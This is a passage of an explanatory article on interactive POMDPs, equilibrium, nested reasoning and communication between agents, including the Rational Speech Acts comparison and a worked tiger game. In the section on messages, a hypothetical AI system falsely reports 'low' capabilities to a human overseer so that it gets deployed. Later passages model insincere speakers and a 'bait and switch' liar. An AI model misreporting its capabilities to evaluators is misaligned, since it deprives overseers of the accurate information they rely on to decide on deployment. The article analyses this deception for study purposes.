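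A perfect Bayesian equilibrium extends the idea to players who learn things during the game. It gives each player a belief at every decision, and the player's strategy must be the best one from that point on, given that belief. The beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule whenever the events so far have positive probability under the equilibrium. Theorists usually justify expecting such play by assuming common knowledge of the game and of everyone's rationality, which is the endless chain of knowing what others know described in the previous section.

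The example of the two police patrols illustrates the first problem that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi see in this approach. The patrols earn 1 each only if exactly one of them enters the area. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one patrol enters while the other stays out, and both earn 1. In the third, each enters with probability 0.5 and earns 0.5 on average. Both patrols can work out all three equilibria and still not know whether to enter.

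Their second objection is that an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do if it suspects that the others aren't following the equilibrium. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium does prescribe an action after every unexpected event. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after an event of probability zero, so the theorist can choose the belief, and the prescribed action may depend on that choice.

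Common knowledge is also hard to establish. If the patrols agree on a plan over a radio that sometimes fails, the sender needs a confirmation, the receiver needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on, so no finite number of messages makes the plan common knowledge. An I-POMDP patrol doesn't need common knowledge to act, and stays out if it gives probability 0.6 to the other patrol entering.

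A game theorist can reply that the I-POMDP also requires an arbitrary choice, the level, which the rules of the game don't determine. Suppose a level-0 patrol expects the other to enter with probability 2/3, and so stays out. A level-1 patrol predicts this and enters, a level-2 patrol stays out, and the choice keeps alternating at higher levels. Two patrols at the same level always make the same choice and earn nothing, while two patrols one level apart earn 1.

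A deeper reasoner can also exploit an agent that reasons at a fixed level. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent, however deeply that opponent reasons. A best reply to a predicted opponent earns more if the prediction is right, but it doesn't have that guarantee.

### Whether learning leads to equilibrium

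The choice between the two approaches would matter less if I-POMDP agents reached equilibrium by learning about each other. The 2005 paper left open whether they do. *On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2006) proved that they do if their initial beliefs satisfy a certain condition. Play then comes within any chosen distance $\epsilon$ of a subjective equilibrium in finite time, and reaches one in the limit.

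In a subjective equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply to its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what the agent will observe. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, if $i$ wrongly believes that $j$ would punish some action, $i$ never takes that action and never finds out that the belief is wrong. A subjective equilibrium therefore need not be a Nash equilibrium.

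The condition, called truth compatibility, is roughly that each agent's initial beliefs must give a positive probability to anything that has a positive probability of happening. This is demanding because it must hold for infinite sequences of events as well as finite ones.

The patrols that learn by counting fail it. Each expects a fixed distribution, but the other in fact alternates for ever between staying out and entering. With the same starting counts as before, 1 for entering and 0.5 for staying out, the first four rounds had probability

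$$\frac{0.5}{1.5}\times\frac{1}{2.5}\times\frac{1.5}{3.5}\times\frac{2}{4.5}\approx0.025.$$

The first ten rounds had probability 0.00026, and each further round roughly halves that probability. This means the full sequence that actually occurs has probability zero under the initial beliefs, so the patrols can fail to learn the pattern.

One way to satisfy the condition is for each agent to give positive probability to the other's actual strategy, which game theorists call a grain of truth. *New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example from Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each believes that the other will cooperate until it meets a defection, or possibly until some fixed number of rounds has passed, and then defect for ever. The best reply to this belief is to cooperate until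 an early defection by the other seems likely enough, and then to defect for ever. This is one of the strategies each player thinks the other might be using, so both have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

The example works because the best reply to the list is also on the list. This is hard to arrange with finite levels. A level-2 $i$ can include the real $j$ in its prior only if $j$ is at level 1 or below, and such a $j$ cannot include the real $i$. So at most one of them can have the other's true model in its prior, although a simpler model might happen to produce the same behaviour. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz report difficulty finding initial beliefs that were both natural and compatible with the truth.

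They consider this a weakness of equilibrium as a solution for such games, since agents may never reach it. It is also a problem for an I-POMDP agent, because the theorem that would have assured it of eventually predicting $j$ correctly requires the same condition.

Theorists have since found a rich enough set of strategies, but these strategies are only limit-computable. This means that a program can keep revising its answer until the answer stops changing, but may never be able to tell that it has stopped. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), many impossibility results followed after game theorists introduced the grain of truth in 1993. The paper proves that, in any computable game with several players, the probability that these strategies are within $\epsilon$ of a best reply approaches 1. The result shows that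 such agents are mathematically possible, but does not provide a procedure that an agent with a deadline could run.

### What a message is worth under each approach

The approaches can lead to different conclusions about whether to believe someone. The following game is adapted from *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025). (MAIDs are multi-agent influence diagrams, which show how several agents' decisions, observations and payoffs depend on one another.) An AI system knows whether its capabilities are low or high. It reports one or the other to a human, who cannot check the report and must decide whether to deploy the system. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for deploying a system with low capabilities, −5 for deploying one with high capabilities, and 0 for not deploying.

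The human should deploy only if the probability of low capabilities is at least 5/6. In this version, low and high capabilities are equally likely, so without a report the human would expect a payoff of −2 from deploying and would refuse.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed cheap talk, in which messages don't directly affect payoffs and the listener cannot verify them. If one report made deployment more likely here, the system would send it whatever its capabilities. So no report can affect the decision, and the human refuses in every equilibrium, which gives the human 0 and the system −1.

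Cheap talk can carry some information when the interests of speaker and listener partly coincide. In Crawford and Sobel's main example, the speaker knows a quantity that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and wants the listener to overestimate it by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the speaker can credibly convey at most whether the quantity is above or below 0.3. An equilibrium in which the listener ignores whatever the speaker says always exists too, so the problem of several equilibria also comes up here.

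Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the speaker more power by letting it commit to a reporting rule, known to the listener, before learning the facts. The system's best rule is to report "low" whenever that is true, and also in one fifth of the cases in which its capabilities are high. After a report of "low", the probability that it is true is $0.5/(0.5+0.1)=5/6$, which is just enough for the human to deploy. The human deploys the system 60 per cent of the time, and the system's expected payoff rises from −1 to 0.2. The human's expected payoff is still 0, the same as with no report.

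The outcome for a finite-level listener depends on its model of the speaker. A literal listener believes the report and deploys whenever it hears "low". A self-interested system that predicts this will always report "low", and the human then loses 2 on average. A listener one level up that is certain it faces such a system ignores the report and refuses to deploy.

Now suppose the listener gives probability $h$ to the speaker being sincere and $1-h$ to it always reporting "low". Then

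$$P(\text{low}\mid\text{"low"})=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5(1-h)}=\frac{1}{2-h},$$

which reaches 5/6 when $h$ is 0.8. A listener with $h=0.9$ therefore deploys when it hears "low", and expects to gain 0.25 on average. It will really gain 0.5 on average if the speaker is sincere and lose 2 if it isn't.

A game theorist could also include sincere speakers in the game. If it were common knowledge that nine speakers in ten were sincere, there would be an equilibrium in which the listener acted exactly as it does in the I-POMDP. The arithmetic is the same, but the equilibrium requires all the players to share the figure of 0.9, while in the I-POMDP it is the listener's own estimate, which may be badly wrong.

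### When the players disagree about the game

In the original example from Foxabbott and colleagues, the players disagree about which game they are in. The system's capabilities are low with probability 0.9, and the human can see them. The human is testing the system's honesty, and gets 1 for deploying it if it reported truthfully and −5 if it did not. The system wrongly thinks that the human cannot see its capabilities, that the human wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system, and that all this is common knowledge.

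Harsanyi's method of drawing everyone's type from a shared distribution cannot produce these beliefs. Under a shared prior, the probability of each situation must equal the average probability that a given player assigns to it. The system always assigns zero probability to the true situation, so the shared prior would too, and then the human could not believe in it either.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that finite games of this kind still have a Nash equilibrium if the players forget nothing they have learned, but in that equilibrium the system can expect the human to act at random even though it believes the human is rational. This can happen because the human is certain that the game the system has in mind is not the real one, so any behaviour in that game, even random behaviour, counts as a best reply for the human.

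Their alternative resembles the way an I-POMDP finds its predictions. It starts with a bottom-level agent that treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, works out that agent's best policy, and then holds that policy fixed when solving for the agent one level up. In the example, the system thinks that the human expects truthful reports. Such a human would deploy only after a report of "low", so the system always reports "low". The real human predicts this, sees the true capabilities and deploys only if the report is true. The system expects to be deployed every time, but it isn't deployed in the one case in ten where its capabilities are high. Its average payoff is 0.8, whereas honest reports would have earned it 1.

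This solution requires every agent to act rationally on its beliefs, but it also depends on the assumption at the lowest level of nesting. Suppose the system instead thought that the human expected random reports. In the imaginary game, the human would then ignore the report and deploy anyway, for an expected payoff of $0.9\times1-0.1\times5=0.4$, so the system would have no reason to hide anything. Whether the model predicts a lie can therefore depend on what one agent supposes about another two layers down, which gives some support to the complaint that the starting point is arbitrary.

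### How many levels people use

When $j$ is a person, experiments can help choose the level. Researchers often use short games in which two players take turns choosing whether to stay, which ends the game, or move to the next position. In *Perspective-Taking and Depth of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Sequential-Move Games*, Zhang, Hedden and Chia (2012) used games of up to three steps to distinguish "myopic" reasoning, which looks ahead only a little, from "predictive" reasoning, which follows the game to its end.

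Suppose there are four positions, where the participant's chances of winning are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8. The opponent wins whenever the participant does not. The participant chooses at the first and third positions, and the opponent chooses at the second.

A myopic opponent at the second position sees that the participant's chance is about to fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and moves on. The participant can then also move on, and finish with a 0.8 chance. A predictive opponent foresees that second move and stays, which leaves the participant with 0.4. A participant should therefore move at the start if they expect a myopic opponent, and stay and keep the 0.6 if they expect a predictive one, so their first choice shows which kind they expect.

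Doshi, Qu, Goodie and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Recursive Reasoning by Humans Using Empirically Informed Interactive POMDPs*, reported two large experiments with sequential games. When the players' payoffs did not always conflict, participants reasoned at level 1 or level 2, more often level 1. In a simpler game where one player's gain was the other's loss, most participants reasoned at level 2, acting as if their opponent would predict their moves.

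*Levels of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Competitive Games* (Goodie, Doshi and Young, 2012) found the same shift in four experiments with college-age adults. Participants who faced a myopic opponent often overestimated its reasoning and chose badly as a result. In the example above, they would have kept the 0.6 when they could have had 0.8. Deeper reasoning therefore doesn't help if it relies on a wrong idea of the opponent.

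*Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games* (Qu, Doshi and Goodie, 2012) fits I-POMDPs of up to level 3 to data from these experiments. It uses softmax choice to allow for mistakes, and adds an exponent $\gamma$ that weakens the evidence in the belief update. The longer games included a third kind of opponent, "super-predictive", which reasons at level 2. Participants thought they were playing against people, but the experimenters had fixed each opponent's type.

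Participants' fitted exponents were 0.16 against myopic opponents, 0.05 against predictive ones and 0.22 against super-predictive ones. An observation that is ten times as likely under one model of the opponent as under another should multiply the odds between them by 10. With an exponent of 0.22 it multiplies them by about 1.7, and with 0.05 by about 1.1. On this account, people can reason several layers deep and still learn very slowly what kind of opponent they face, so their initial assumptions matter a great deal.

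Qu and colleagues then tested the models on data they had not used for fitting, measuring how closely each model reproduced the participants' scores for choosing well. For the group facing super-predictive opponents, the mean squared error was 0.4502 for random choice, 0.0082 for a version of fictitious play, and below 0.001 for both versions of the I-POMDP. The group facing myopic opponents is a weaker test, because random choice already had an error of only 0.0041. The better I-POMDP version had an error of 0.0014, while fictitious play did worse than random choice, at 0.0123.

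A good fit does not prove that people use nested reasoning. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* examined matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Many of the children and adults seemed to use theory of mind, but a simpler rule based only on the previous round often described participants better.

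A person's level also doesn't seem to be a stable trait. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2012) measured the same people's levels in several games. The levels were fairly consistent within one family of games but almost uncorrelated within another, and even the ranking of who reasoned more deeply changed from game to game. An agent that has worked out someone's level in one setting should therefore keep a wide prior over it in the next.

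## Messages as actions and as evidence

When $j$ can speak, $i$ has evidence beyond what it observes for itself, but $j$ may have chosen its words for their effect on $i$. The communicative I-POMDP, or CIPOMDP, treats each message as an action by the speaker and an observation by the listener. Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari (2019), in *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions*, set it out in a three-page abstract, and Gmytrasiewicz gave the full version in 2020. For agent $i$ it consists of

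$$\langle IS_{i,l},\;A_i,\;\mathcal M_i,\;\Omega_i,\;T_i,\;O_i,\;R_i\rangle.$$

The only new component is $\mathcal M_i$, the set of messages that $i$ can send and receive. At every step, each agent chooses a physical action and a message together. The message may be "nil", meaning silence.

Every other message is a probability statement about something in the agents' belief space. It can concern the world ("the tiger is on the left with probability 0.6"), another agent's beliefs, or what somebody will do next. The speaker doesn't have to believe the message, so an agent that gives "left" a probability of 0.4 can send "0.6". Silence can be evidence too. If $i$ expects $j$ to speak whenever it is fairly sure where the tiger is, then $j$'s silence suggests it isn't sure.

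Statements that are only about beliefs can still carry a lot of information about the world, as in a puzzle that Gmytrasiewicz quotes. Cheryl's birthday is May 15, 16 or 19, June 17 or 18, July 14 or 16, or August 14, 15 or 17. Albert knows only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says that he doesn't know the date, and that he knows Bernard doesn't either. Bernard would know the date if the day were the 18th or 19th, since each appears only once, so the month can't be May or June. Bernard then says that he now knows the date, which rules out the 14th. Albert says that he knows it too, so the month can't be August, which still has two dates left. The birthday is therefore July 16.

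The reward function $R_i$ now depends on the message $i$ sends, so sending one can reduce $i$'s reward. The transition function $T_i$ does not depend on messages. Opening a door moves the tiger, but announcing its location does not. A message can affect the world only by changing the other agent's beliefs and so its later actions. Since $j$ has already chosen its current action when the message arrives, $i$ gains nothing by sending one with only one step left, unless $R_i$ rewards the message itself.

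### The belief update with messages

Write $m_j$ for the message $j$ sent to $i$ and $m_i$ for the one $i$ sent to $j$. Gmytrasiewicz's Proposition 1 then gives $i$'s new belief as

$$b_i'(is')=\beta\sum_{is}b_i(is)\sum_{a_j}P(m_j,a_j\mid\theta_j)\,T_i(s,a,s')\,O_i(s',a,o_i)\sum_{o_j}O_j(s',a,o_j)\,\tau(b_j,a_j,m_j,o_j,m_i,b_j')$$

Where the I-POMDP update uses the probability of $j$'s action, this one uses the joint probability of $j$'s action and message. Its $\tau$ term, which simulates $j$'s own belief update, now depends on both messages. The update assumes that messages arrive unaltered. If the channel could garble them, $i$ would also need probabilities for what $j$ had sent given what $i$ received, and for what $j$ had received given what $i$ sent.

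The calculations below depend on the timing of messages. A message that arrives at step 3 was sent at step 2, so it reflects what the speaker believed before its latest observation.

In this formula, listener $i$'s updated belief depends on three things. The first is its prior belief, $b_i(is)$. The second is whether the message reflects what speaker $j$ believes, which is captured by the sincerity term $P(m_j,a_j\mid\theta_j)$. The third is whether $j$'s belief reflects the world. To judge this, $i$ relies on how its own belief links the state of the world to $j$'s belief, and it maintains that link by simulating what $j$ would have observed.

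Joe's weather report shows how much sincerity and accuracy can each matter. Suppose the weather is either mild, about 60 degrees, or cold, about 45, and you give "cold" a probability of 0.05. Joe says it is 45. If he were certain to be both sincere and right, you would be sure it was cold. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that his app is showing the temperature in Chicago, which is 45 half the time, your probability for "cold" rises only to 0.5, even if Joe is sincere. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that he is a prankster who would say "45" in any weather, it rises only to 0.26.

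The modeller can represent Joe's mistake about the app by making the app's setting part of the state of the world. Joe can then be nearly certain that it is set to Palo Alto while you are less certain.

The sincerity term covers the message and the action jointly, so Joe's clothes affect how strongly his words count as evidence. Suppose people who believe it is cold put on shorts 2 per cent of the time, those who believe it is mild do so half the time, and pranksters dress for the weather they expect. If Joe says "45" while putting on shorts, your probability for "cold" falls to about 0.02, which is lower than before he spoke, because a prank is now by far the most likely explanation.

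### Where sincerity comes from

Gmytrasiewicz does not give agents a fixed level of honesty. They are sincere to the extent that it pays. The value to $j$ of a message and action together, $U_{\theta_j}(m_j,a_j)$, comes from the Bellman equation, with the maximum now taken over message-action pairs. It includes the immediate reward, the cost of the message, and the discounted value of what follows once $i$ has heard it. Softmax choice then turns these values into probabilities:

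$$P(m_j,a_j\mid\theta_j)=\frac{\exp[\lambda U_{\theta_j}(m_j,a_j)]}{\sum_{m,a}\exp[\lambda U_{\theta_j}(m,a)]}$$

For example, suppose $j$ can say only "left" or "right", naming the door with the tiger. It expects $i$ to open the other door on the next step while $j$ listens. In the cooperative game, $j$ gets 9 if $i$ finds the gold and −101 if $i$ meets the tiger. If $j$ believes the tiger is behind the left door with probability $p$, saying "left" has an expected value of $9p-101(1-p)$ and saying "right" has an expected value of $9(1-p)-101p$. The first value minus the second is $110(2p-1)$.

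With $\lambda=0.1$, a $j$ that believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.6 says "left" with probability 0.90, and a $j$ whose belief is 0.94 is almost certain to say it. When an $i$ that has heard one growl from the left receives the message "left" from a $j$ that has also heard one growl, $i$'s belief that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.60 to 0.67. It would rise to 0.69 if $i$ were sure that $j$ always named the likelier side. If $j$ wanted $i$ to meet the tiger, the same formula would make $j$ more likely to send the false message.

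Softmax choice doesn't guarantee that a speaker will report its exact belief, even to a friend. If a literal-minded $i$ would open the right door after hearing either "0.95" or "0.99", and nothing later depends on which it heard, the two messages have the same value to $j$, so the formula gives them the same probability. The message therefore tends to reveal only which action the speaker would like the listener to take.

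### Comparison with Grice and the Rational Speech Acts model

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity governed by maxims. His maxim of quality tells speakers to say only what they know to be true. Course notes from Stanford (2018) compare the maxims to contractual obligations, because breaking one doesn't refute it. If a listener can rely on speakers to follow the maxim of quality, its model doesn't need a term for their sincerity. Gmytrasiewicz drops the maxim and uses the payoffs to determine how much to believe a speaker.

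The softmax formula comes from work that kept the maxim. In Frank and Goodman's (2012) Rational Speech Acts model, speakers choose their words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, illustrate the model with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of these objects in mind and may say one word.

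A literal listener that hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. A speaker who means the blue circle could say "blue", which leads this listener to the right object half the time, or "circle", which always does. With the softmax parameter at 1, the speaker says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so each has a probability of 1/2. A listener that knows all this and hears "blue" therefore gives the square a probability of

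$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/3}=0.6.$$

It leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said so.

In this model, the value of an utterance $u$ when the speaker means $s$ is $\log P_{L_0}(s\mid u)-C(u)$, where $L_0$ is the literal listener and $C$ is the cost of speaking. Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's choice depends on whether the utterance is true, how many possibilities it excludes and how little effort it takes, which they match to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. A false utterance leads the literal listener to give the true state zero probability, so its value is $\log 0$, or minus infinity, and the speaker never chooses it.

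A CIPOMDP speaker also chooses by softmax, but it maximises its own payoff, and a false message may have the highest value. The two kinds of speaker differ even when they choose at random. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) notes that a Rational Speech Acts speaker with a softmax parameter of zero still picks only among true utterances. A CIPOMDP speaker with $\lambda=0$ is equally likely to send any message, so the listener learns nothing from the one it receives.

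Researchers have since added other motives to Rational Speech Acts. To explain white lies, Yoon and colleagues gave the speaker a second goal, making the listener believe something pleasant, and weighted it against informing the listener. If meanings were strictly true or false, saying "your talk was amazing" after a poor talk would still have an informative utility of minus infinity, so the speaker would never say it unless informing had zero weight. The explanation therefore needs meanings that come in degrees, which the framework also allows.

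Some versions of the model also deal with poorly informed speakers. If someone who has seen only a plate of crumbs says that John ate "some of the pizza", a listener shouldn't conclude that John left any. If the speaker has also seen inside the box, the listener has good reason to conclude that John left some, since the speaker could otherwise have said "all". A CIPOMDP listener draws the same distinction when it considers how well the speaker's belief reflects the world.

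### A sincere exchange at the tiger's doors

Gmytrasiewicz works through an exchange of messages between two agents who both know they are playing the cooperative tiger game. Deception is "ill advised" in this game, and the example assumes that both agents report their exact beliefs. It does not derive this from the softmax formula.

The exchange starts from the earlier example of two listeners whose hearing is 60 per cent accurate. At step 2, after hearing one growl from the left, $i$ gives probability 0.36 to "the tiger is on the left and $j$ is at 0.6", 0.16 to "the tiger is on the right and $j$ is at 0.6", and the remaining 0.48 to the two cases in which $j$ is at 0.4. Each agent then sends its belief and listens again. At step 3, $i$ hears a second growl from the left and receives the message "0.6".

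For a sincere speaker, the sincerity term is 1 if $j$ believed 0.6 and 0 otherwise. This removes the two cases in which $j$ believed 0.4. The update must still include $i$'s new growl and the growl that $j$ may have heard in the meantime. Because $j$ has also received $i$'s message of "0.6", its belief is now 0.77 if its second growl came from the left and 0.60 if it came from the right.

| Tiger | $j$'s new belief in "left" | Old belief × $i$'s growl × $j$'s growl | After dividing by 0.28 |
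|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.77 | 0.36 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1296 | 0.46 |
| Left | 0.60 | 0.36 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0864 | 0.31 |
| Right | 0.77 | 0.16 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0256 | 0.09 |
| Right | 0.60 | 0.16 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0384 | 0.14 |

The first two rows give "left" a total of 0.77, which is what $i$ would believe if it had heard three growls from the left itself, so the message had exactly the same effect as one extra growl. $i$ worked out what $j$ must have heard to believe 0.6 and added that to its own evidence. Adopting 0.6 as its own belief would have made $i$ less confident in "left".

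The table below shows the exchange if every growl and message continues to favour "left". The last column gives the number of growls that would lead a lone listener to the same belief.

| Step | $i$ hears | Message from $j$ | $i$'s belief in "left" | $i$'s action | Equivalent growls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 0.50 | listen | 0 |
| 2 | left | nil | 0.60 | listen | 1 |
| 3 | left | "0.6" | 0.77 | listen | 3 |
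| 4 | left | "0.77" | 0.88 | listen | 5 |
| 5 | left | "0.88" | 0.94 | open right door | 7 |

From step 3 onwards, $i$ gains two growls' worth of evidence per step, one it hears itself and one $j$ reports. Without messages, it would not reach 0.94 until step 8. The run is lucky in either case, since the probability that seven growls in a row come from the left is about 1.5 per cent.

The figures also show that $i$ avoids counting evidence twice. The message "0.77" that $i$ receives at step 4 rests on three growls, but one of them is $i$'s own first growl, which $j$ learned about from $i$'s message. If $i$ treated the report as entirely new evidence, it would add three growls to the four it already had and reach a belief of 0.94, when the evidence supports only 0.88. If both agents made this mistake, their beliefs would reach 0.998 one step later.

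$i$ avoids this because it has kept track of what $j$ might believe. Before the message arrives, $i$ already knows from the table that $j$'s belief is either 0.77 or 0.60, depending on $j$'s second growl. $i$ learns from the message which value is correct, so it gains only the information from that one growl. This works because $i$ knows that $j$ is sincere and how well $j$ hears. Gmytrasiewicz points out that exchanging beliefs under those conditions may be equivalent to exchanging the observations themselves.

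### What the messages are worth

When $i$ opens the right door at step 5, its expected payoff depends heavily on $j$:

| What $j$ does | $i$'s expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Opens the right door too | 20 × 0.94 − 50 × 0.06 = 15.8 |
| Listens | 9 × 0.94 − 101 × 0.06 = 2.4 |
| Opens the left door | −100 |

If $j$ would otherwise listen, even a 3 per cent chance that it opens the left door makes the expected payoff negative. So $i$ can use messages to learn more about both the tiger and what $j$ will do.

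Suppose an agent opens a door when its belief is 0.94 and listens when it is 0.88. After the messages, $i$ knows that $j$ has heard at least three growls from the left and has learned of three of the growls $i$ heard. So $j$'s belief is now 0.94 or 0.88, depending on the latest growl it heard, and $j$ cannot be about to open the left door. The probability that $j$'s belief is 0.94 is 0.59. When $i$ accounts for both the tiger's position and $j$'s belief, opening the right door is worth 10.3 to $i$.

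An $i$ that reaches 0.94 without messages, by hearing seven growls, is just as sure about the tiger, but $j$ has probably heard a mixture of growls and will almost certainly go on listening. Opening the door is then worth only about 3.0. On these assumptions, the messages more than triple the value of the same belief about the tiger, because the agents are much more likely to act together. The messages also save three rounds of listening, at 2 points a round.

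### The literal agents at the bottom

A speaker chooses its message by predicting how a listener one level below it will react, and a listener interprets a message by simulating a speaker one level below it. Level-0 agents have no lower-level agent to simulate, so Gmytrasiewicz has them send messages to, and receive them from, "no one in particular".

A literal speaker stays silent with some fixed probability and otherwise reports its true belief about the most important variables. Its silence therefore carries no information about the tiger, unlike the silence of a speaker that chooses when to speak. A literal listener moves part of the way from its own belief to the message it has received:

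$$b'=(1-w)\,b+w\,m,\qquad 0\le w\le 1$$

Gmytrasiewicz proposes learning the weight $w$ and the speaker's probability of speaking by reinforcement, but leaves the details to later work. Both could grow if relying on messages had brought good rewards in the past.

This weighted average is not a Bayesian update. If two agents have each heard one growl from the left, both hold a belief of 0.6, and pooling their evidence gives 0.69. Averaging their beliefs gives 0.6 for any $w$, since an average cannot exceed the higher of the two beliefs. Averaging also counts a repeated message as new evidence. With $w=0.5$, a listener that starts at 0.5 and hears "0.9" three times moves to 0.7, 0.8 and then 0.85, even if the speaker has learned nothing in between.

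The averaging rule also causes a problem in the last step of the sincere exchange. The $j$ that $i$ models is at level 1, so it regards $i$ as a literal listener. After two growls from the left and a message of "0.6", a literal listener would believe at most 0.69, but the real $i$ sends "0.77". A level-1 $j$ that expected an exact and sincere report would have given this message probability zero, so Bayes' rule would leave its next belief undefined. Gmytrasiewicz works out only the first exchange of messages in detail. To send the "0.88" that $i$ receives at step 5, $j$ must know that $i$ has been combining evidence correctly, which takes more than one level.

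Communication above level 0 depends on the literal listener paying some attention to messages. If it ignored them, a level-1 speaker would find all free messages equally valuable and choose among them at random, so a level-2 listener would learn nothing from them. The same would hold at every higher level. This resembles the equilibrium of cheap talk in which nobody listens and nobody has a reason to say anything in particular.

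The Rational Speech Acts model has a similar foundation. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) starts from an assumed literal interpretation, a function that scores how well an utterance fits each of several images. The paper numbers speakers and listeners in one sequence, and the best-studied listeners are at levels 0 and 2. The literal listener in Rational Speech Acts does follow Bayes' rule, updating on the utterance being true.

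Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, adapt Gmytrasiewicz's literal speaker for a simpler setting, in which an agent acts and sends messages while a passive observer tries to work out its goal. They show that this setting is a special case of the CIPOMDP if the agent and observer can both see the state of the world, the observer also sees the agent's actions, and the agent knows the observer's type from the start. The observer assumes that each message is correct, incorrect or nil with fixed probabilities (0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 in their experiments).

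In one of their examples, an agent in a maze has five possible goals, each with a colour and a shape. It walks north-east until the observer has almost ruled out two of them. The agent then sends "green" and later "square", which leaves one likely goal. If it had sent "green" at the start, three goals would have remained likely. The agent plans its messages, but the observer interprets them as the output of a fixed rule.

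### Learning what messages mean

Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, replace the weighted average with a Bayesian rule. Their literal listener still has no model of the speaker. It treats messages as something the environment produces, at unknown rates that may differ from state to state, and learns those rates by counting. If $c(s,m)$ is the number of times it has received message $m$ in state $s$, it expects to receive $m$ there again with probability

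$$P(m\mid s,c)=\frac{c(s,m)+1}{\sum_{m'}c(s,m')+|\mathcal M|}$$

where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of possible messages. With four messages, the listener starts by giving each a probability of 1/4. After receiving the same one five times in a state, it gives that message a probability of 6/9 there. Since it can't see the state, it doesn't know for certain which count to increase, so it holds a belief over states and counts together.

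Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz illustrate the idea with two states, "+" and "−", and two messages with the same names. The listener doesn't know whether the message matches the state with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, and considers these equally likely. Its own sensor is right 85 per cent of the time. If it observes "+" and receives the message "+", its probability that the state is "+" becomes 0.85, the same as with the sensor alone. But its probability that messages always match the state rises from 0.33 to 0.57, and its probability that they never match falls from 0.33 to 0.10.

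So the listener learns about the speaker from the first message, but nothing about the world. In this example, the same holds for later messages while the state stays the same. A second "+" from both sources raises the probability of "+" to 0.97, again the same as with the sensor alone. This is because the listener began with no idea whether messages indicate the state or its opposite, and a constant message fits both readings equally well. Once the state can change, what the listener has learned about the speaker begins to help it infer the state.

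In simulations of the tiger game, the listener's estimates came close to the true message rates after 30 steps. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz also compared this literal listener with an ordinary POMDP agent that received no messages, while both agents only listened. The literal listener's belief about the tiger became less uncertain in every setting they tried. But the test measured confidence, not accuracy, and it supplied the same message at every step, which can make an agent more confident even when it is wrong.

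The rule gives level-1 speakers a reason to communicate with the listener and, unlike the weighted average, lets a listener learn that a source is useless. It still assumes that the rates are fixed. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz note that a more sophisticated speaker could exploit this by earning trust with accurate messages before sending a false one, a "bait and switch".

### What the language leaves out

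Gmytrasiewicz leaves questions, commands and statements about the past for later work. None of these fits easily into the tuple. A question such as "Where is the tiger?" doesn't assign probabilities to anything, although an agent could send "0.5" to show that it doesn't know and hope for a reply. Instead of sending the command "Open the right door", an agent could announce that it is about to open that door itself. The paper also doesn't fully describe which insincere messages a speaker might consider. Since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, the set of messages may be infinite, which makes planning harder.

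The agents also need to agree in advance on what each message means. In the tiger game they exchange numbers, so the problem doesn't arise, but people rarely attach probabilities to what they say. The Rational Speech Acts model has gone further in interpreting ordinary language, and Scontras and colleagues describe a version by Kao and Goodman that covers irony about the weather. When someone in California calls a beautiful day "terrible", the listener knows that terrible weather is very unlikely there, and infers that the speaker has strong feelings about how good it is. The CIPOMDP can't interpret Joe's "45" this way. If he means it as a joke and expects you to realize that, you can only attribute it to a bad app or to Joe's insincerity.

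## Weighing a message from a speaker who may be lying

In the sincere exchange about the tiger, both agents knew that they shared the cooperative payoffs, so neither had a reason to lie. Gmytrasiewicz ends the example by removing that knowledge. Agent $i$ now suspects that $j$ has different payoffs and may gain if $i$ opens the wrong door. In the model, $i$ divides its probability between two possible frames for $j$, friend and foe.

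The belief update stays the same, but there are more interactive states. After one growl at 60 per cent accuracy, $i$ had four to consider, with the tiger on the left or right and $j$'s belief at 0.6 or 0.4. With two frames, friend and foe, there are eight. When the message "0.6" arrives, $i$ rules out the friend who believes 0.4, as before, but keeps the foe who believes 0.4, because that foe heard a growl from the right and wants $i$ to open the right-hand door. The sincerity term is now high for a friend whose message matches its belief and for a foe whose message doesn't.

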